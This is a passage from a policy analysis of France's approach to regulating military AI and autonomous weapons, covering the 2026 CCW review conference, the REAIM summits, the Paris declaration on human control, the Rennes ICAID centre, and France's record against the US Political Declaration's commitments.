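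The main dispute was over which forum should host the talks. Le Grip wanted to tie the resolution more closely to the CCW and to delete its call for a conference of like-minded states. She argued that a treaty binds only the states that sign it, so one without the main developers of autonomous weapons would achieve little and would divide diplomatic effort. The committee rejected both proposals. Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, accused France of hypocrisy for confining the talks to a forum where it knows Russia refuses any progress, and then blaming Russia. Pribetich wanted the CCW to remain the main forum, with willing states also moving ahead outside it.

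The foreign affairs committee adopted the resolution on 15 July, with further amendments. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the minutes of the meeting, the vote was unanimous among those who cast one. The published records give no breakdown by party for either committee's final vote, but the July speeches show where the groups stood:

| Group | Position in July 2026 |
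|---|---|
| Rassemblement national | For, but regretted diluting France's position in a European doctrine |
| Ensemble pour la République (Macron's party) | Welcomed the work, but asked how a treaty could attract the major powers |
| La France insoumise | Welcomed negotiations, but distrusted the CCW |
| Écologiste et social | For, and called French doctrine insufficiently clear |
| Les Démocrates | For, with caution |
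| Socialistes | For, as sponsors |
| Horizons | For, provided the text continued to protect partial autonomy |
| LIOT | For |

This breadth of support is impressive, but it came in a committee vote, not a vote of the full Assembly, and the attendance list names only twelve committee members as present. The chair explained that the text would become final without a debate in the full Assembly unless someone asked to put it on the agenda within fifteen clear days of publication.

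Those who agreed also had different ideas of what a treaty should prohibit. Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) defined fully autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can choose and attack a target without human control, and counted 26 states in favour of a ban. Whether that definition covers the tank-hunting munition depends on whether a commander's instructions before launch count as control, and France says they can. Jean-Louis Roumégas, speaking for the Ecologists in July, doubted that such distinctions hold in combat. He cited Israel's targeting software in Gaza, which was supposed only to support decisions but left people a few seconds to check each target. France's proposed protocol would not cover such software unless it formed part of an autonomous weapon.

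### The November 2026 review conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In July, Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from Macron's party, had told the foreign affairs committee that about twenty states, including Austria and Mexico, wanted an immediate ban. He said the United States considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, while Russia and China wavered between obstruction and abstention. He described France as holding a middle position with Britain, Germany and Japan.

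By the middle of the week, many more states supported binding rules than wanted an immediate ban. Stop Killer Robots gave its count in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would be a bare majority of the UN's 193 members, but it was not enough under the consensus rule.

On 20 November the conference extended the experts' drafting work to 2028, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The parties did not agree to start negotiating a protocol. They left it to the experts to recommend whether their document should be legally binding.

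Measured against France's 2024 position, this outcome is a partial success at best. The talks continued and stayed in the CCW, which was one of France's two conditions. But France had already chosen a protocol as the legal form, and the conference returned that question to the experts for up to two more years. The deputies had also asked for negotiations to open at this conference, and they did not. The recommendation in 2028 will face the same difficulty, because a state that opposes a treaty can block consensus on one.

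The result strengthens Saintoul's criticism of the forum. France defends the CCW because the major powers take part, but their participation has limited value if they use it to prevent negotiations. Le Grip's objection still has force, because a treaty signed elsewhere would not bind the United States, Russia or China without their consent. Pribetich answers that a treaty with enough members can change industrial practice and military doctrine even in states that stay out, citing the ban on anti-personnel mines. That is plausible for a weapon that armies can replace and that disgusts the public, but less certain for software that many armies expect to give them an advantage. When Ledoux asked how France could bring the major powers along, Pribetich left the answer to the diplomats.

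### Whether the Declaration held France back

The Political Declaration left France free to pursue a treaty in other forums. Four months after endorsing the American text, France submitted the seven-government proposal for prohibitions, and later in 2024 it explicitly supported a protocol. France therefore moved further from the American position on a treaty after the endorsement. The endorsement did not necessarily cause the move, because France had been developing the two-tier approach in CCW working papers since 2021.

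The two texts are also fairly compatible. Both the Declaration and France's proposed regulations include legal reviews, testing, training and safeguards. A protocol would make these duties binding for autonomous weapons and add limits on targets, time and area, an explicit requirement of human control, and the ban on weapons outside that control. The Declaration would still cover more kinds of software.

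France's endorsement could indirectly make a treaty less likely. A government that opposes a treaty can cite the Declaration as proof that voluntary rules are enough, and each endorsement by a country like France makes that argument a little stronger. Campaigners feared this from the beginning. But France's insistence on the CCW is a much greater obstacle, because it gives opponents of a treaty a veto over the protocol that France supports. France had chosen that forum a decade before it endorsed the Declaration.

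## The REAIM summits and France's record since the endorsement

The REAIM summits cover the same broad field as the Political Declaration, but companies, universities and campaigners attend alongside governments. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. Each of the three summits so far has produced a non-binding text.

### The three REAIM texts

The Hague *Call to Action* was undemanding. According to IET, the British engineering institution, its signatories pledged to develop and use military AI in line with "international legal obligations" and without undermining international security, stability and accountability. IET counts the United States, China and more than sixty other states as signatories. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, puts the total at more than fifty. The text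 adds little of substance to the Political Declaration, but it won the support of China, which never backed the Declaration.

The Seoul *Blueprint for Action* followed in September 2024. According to Palayer and Bruun, 63 states support its twenty actions, which cover AI's effect on peace and security, responsible use in practice, and future governance. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* reported that South Korean officials said the blueprint addressed many of the same issues as the American declaration.

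The Seoul text does add two points. One concerns preventing AI from helping terrorists and others to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The other is a call to "maintain human control and involvement" over nuclear weapons employment, quoted in AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The drafters of the Political Declaration had removed a very similar clause ten months earlier. China refused to endorse the Seoul text mainly because of this language, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security. France had already made this promise in 2022.

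These accounts of the first two summits give total endorsements but do not name France. France very probably endorsed both texts. Palayer and Bruun name China, India and Israel as the important participants that did not endorse the Seoul text. In 2025, France told the United Nations that any new process should build on REAIM's discussions.

France endorsed the third text and is one of the 45 states listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The other ten joined later.

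The A Coruña summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is the most practical of the three. Several of its recommendations go beyond the Declaration's ten measures:

- Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, with a degree of human involvement that suits the situation, the technology and the operator's training and fatigue.
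- States should conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare. Measure B mentions such reviews only as an example of an appropriate step.
- Forces should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents.
- Governments should encourage their departments to name a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.
- States should share information about their oversight and legal review methods, and explore visits to each other's centres of excellence, where national security allows.

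The recommendation on decision support partly fills the gap left by the removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Declaration. The nuclear clause, however, was dropped again. RSIS finds this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The commitment in *Pathways to Action* is also worded more weakly than the Declaration's. States that endorse the Declaration "will" implement its measures, while *Pathways to Action* only invites states and others to follow its recommendations "as applicable".

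Parts of *Pathways to Action* closely resemble France's 2025 submission to the United Nations. France had written that militaries should qualify AI systems against requirements proportionate to the expected benefits and risks, and should tie each system to defined uses for which they have tested it. *Pathways to Action* makes both points in nearly the same words, and repeats France's call for a training phase before operational use. The similarities suggest that France helped to shape the text as well as endorsing it, though they do not prove that French diplomats drafted those passages.

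### Why Washington stayed out

The United States had endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts, but its policy had changed by February 2026. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepted "any lawful use" of AI. Before the February summit, Just Security predicted that the United States would play little part in it.

The United States gave its clearest official explanation in October 2025, when it voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI after supporting the previous one. It argued that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and American forces. It also said that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

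Neither Just Security nor Dawn quotes an American explanation for the US position at A Coruña itself, and REAIM is not a UN body. But the United States had also let the meetings under its own non-binding declaration lapse, which suggests it had lost interest in international rules for military AI generally and did not object only to the UN or to a particular clause.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some states hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, gave a different reason: some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

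France and the United States took opposite sides at the UN. France co-sponsored the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, as Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin explain in the 2026 SIPRI Yearbook.

France wants these discussions to lead to a dedicated UN process on military AI. In its 2025 submission, it says that states that develop and use such systems absolutely must take part, and it wants decisions made by consensus. Requiring consensus would recreate the main problem of the CCW, because the United States could block a process it already opposes.

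### The Paris declaration on human control

France promoted its own initiative, the *Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems* of 11 February 2025, at the Paris AI Action Summit. It is separate from the summit's general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which sixty states signed, according to *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* by the Dutch think tank HCSS. France reports that 28 countries support the weapons declaration, about half as many as endorsed the Political Declaration, but its submission does not name them.

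As France summarises the central pledge, supporting states will not authorise life-or-death decisions by autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This goes further than the American text, which does not renounce any weapon or use.

The pledge is still narrow. It applies only to weapons, not to the logistics, planning and personnel software that the Political Declaration also covers. The word "completely" creates the same loophole as in the ban France proposed in Geneva, and both texts would allow the tank-hunting munition.

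The Paris declaration is therefore best understood as a way to gather support for France's position on LAWS. A state could support it without doing anything about testing, audits or bias. To address those, it would need measures like those in the Political Declaration.

### What became of the Political Declaration

The endorsing states met for the first time on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. France chaired none of them, and Akin Gump does not say whether it attended. The organisers of a side event at the United Nations described the work as holding expert exchanges, sharing best practices and helping states with less capacity.

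The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. France has not publicly withdrawn its endorsement, but two of the six commitments, to continue discussions and to promote and refine the measures, depend on cooperation among the endorsing states. The text does not prevent France or another endorsing state from convening a meeting, but a meeting without the United States would lack the government that wrote the text and ran the process.

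Just Security suggested that REAIM could take over the practical work, but that may be difficult too. RSIS notes that the A Coruña summit ended with no sign of whether there would be another in 2027.

### French institutions and the Rennes centre

France's defence AI policy predates the Political Declaration. The Ministry of the Armed Forces traces it to a strategy begun in 2019. On 18 January 2024, two months after the Declaration's launch, the ministry issued an instruction defining a strategy to accelerate the use of AI across all of its services. The minister, Sébastien Lecornu, presented this strategy in March. On 1 May the ministry established a defence AI agency, AMIAD, to develop and deploy AI for French forces.

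AMIAD's work includes a command-and-control system called Arcadia and a partnership with the French company Mistral. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with the agency's technical deputy director, lists three uses of the partnership: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon. If one general-purpose model serves several of these uses, the ministry should define each use under measure H and test it separately, because a model that drafts contracts well may plan missions badly.

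France's 2025 submission is the most useful public account of what its forces do with AI. It describes a system that sorts acoustic data for sonar analysts, an offline translator for talking to civilians, and software that warns flight instructors when a trainee pilot is struggling. But it gives only the purpose of each system, with no test results or error rates.

France also explains in the submission that legal review should be able to impose restrictions on a weapon as well as prevent its acquisition. It writes that the exact procedure "will have to adapt" to changing algorithms, the technical skills reviewers need, and reassessment after deployment. So France had a procedure in 2025 but had apparently not finished adjusting it to machine learning.

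In November 2026 the ministry announced another institution, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), in Rennes, Brittany. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reports that ICAID will develop common methods for evaluating military AI, share good practice and help allied systems work together. It will not build AI for the forces. It should have at least 34 staff, half of them French.

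France originally planned ICAID as a NATO centre of excellence. France had won support from London, Berlin and Rome despite early American resistance, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). But NATO had frozen the creation of such centres, so France went ahead without the alliance and hopes for accreditation later.

At a conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, but not Britain, announced that they intended to join. According to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026), France and its partners still have to write the founding texts and aim for full operation during 2027.

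ICAID could do some of what the Declaration's working groups were supposed to do, especially if it publishes its evaluation methods. But the ministry says ICAID's aim is to "accelerate AI readiness in support of operations", which is different from restraint. Better evaluation serves both aims, but they conflict when a test shows that a system the forces want is unreliable.

### Pendragon and human control

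Pendragon will be the French army's first robotic combat unit, due from summer 2027. AMIAD runs the project with the army's Future Combat Command. The unit will have about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones. *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) describes them as able to carry out missions "en totale autonomie" (in full autonomy).

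If the phrase meant that the robots could set their own objectives, Pendragon would break France's promise not to use LAWS. It more likely means that nobody steers them during a mission. Under the Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 definition, robots that stay within limits set by their commander are PALWS, even if they fire without further approval. De Roucy-Rochegonde does not say whether the robots could change those limits or whether they will fire during autonomous missions.

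France's official statements on human control apply to Pendragon but are too general to answer these questions. In its 2025 submission, France says that humans must always be responsible for the design, deployment and use of military AI, and that operators and commanders must be able to use their own judgement and reject a system's results. But France warns that too much control could remove the benefit of using AI, and it wants commanders to be able to vary the level of autonomy as the fighting changes.

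The French position therefore permits two versions of Pendragon. In one, a soldier would approve every strike. In the other, a commander would define an area and a type of target, and the drones would find and attack targets there without further approval. The ministry could clear up much of the doubt by publishing the rules for opening fire, or at least the main conclusions of a legal review.

### The commitments one by one

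The table below marks an item "done" only if there is evidence that France has acted on it. A statement that forces *should* test or train does not count. "Unreported" means that public evidence does not show whether France has acted. The first ten rows are the Declaration's measures, and the last six are the commitments of endorsing states.

| Commitment | Public evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
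| A. Adopt and implement principles | AI strategy for the whole ministry; no account of how each service applies the principles | Partly done |
| B. Legal compliance | Legal review procedure, still adapting to machine learning | Partly done |
| C. Senior oversight | Service chiefs approve entry into service; no account of oversight during development | Partly done |
| D. Unintended bias | France recognises the risk but reports no bias tests | Unreported |
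| E. Appropriate care | Too vague to check | Unreported |
| F. Audit | No published audit or account of access to suppliers' data | Unreported |
| G. Training | France calls for training before operational use | Unreported |
| H. Defined uses | Published purposes for several systems | Partly done |
| I. Lifecycle testing | France describes a risk-based method but publishes no results | Unreported |
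| J. Safeguards | General statements on human control | Unreported |
| Implement the measures | As above | Partly done |
| Publicise the commitment and release information | France is on the public list; its 2025 submission describes relevant practice but not the Declaration | Partly done |
| Support other efforts | A Coruña text, Paris declaration and UN resolution | Done |
| Continue discussions among endorsing states | No published French role; meetings stopped in 2025 | Unreported |
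| Promote and refine the measures | No published French proposal | Unreported |
| Promote the measures to other states | France recommends similar measures at the UN under its own name | Partly done |

Some of these findings are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Measure B also asks states to consider how AI could help them apply IHL and protect civilians, and France has clearly done that. Its submission discusses better estimates of collateral damage, a wider choice of weapons for each strike, and drones that find mines. France also goes further on bias than the Defence Ethics Committee. Its submission gives the example of ethnic bias from unrepresentative population data and recommends recording errors and retraining systems, but does not say how often French forces do this.

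Military secrecy partly explains the many "unreported" entries. France has good reasons not to publish the failure rate of a system that identifies submarines. But it could probably report how many people it has trained, which office oversees high-consequence systems, and whether its contracts guarantee access to suppliers' data, since that information would be of little help to an enemy.

Nothing on the public record shows that France took any of these steps because of the Political Declaration. Legal reviews follow from Article 36. The Paris declaration continues the policy France was already pursuing in Geneva, and the Rennes centre began as a NATO project. The 2024 ministerial instruction is the only step whose timing suggests a possible link, but the ministry presents it as a development of the 2019 strategy.

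The Declaration may have had some influence inside the ministry that officials never mentioned. But France's 2025 submission already covered legal reviews, testing and training, so France could have met much of the second commitment just by citing the Declaration there. It may have seen no point in citing an American text that the new administration had stopped promoting, or it may never have given the Declaration much weight.
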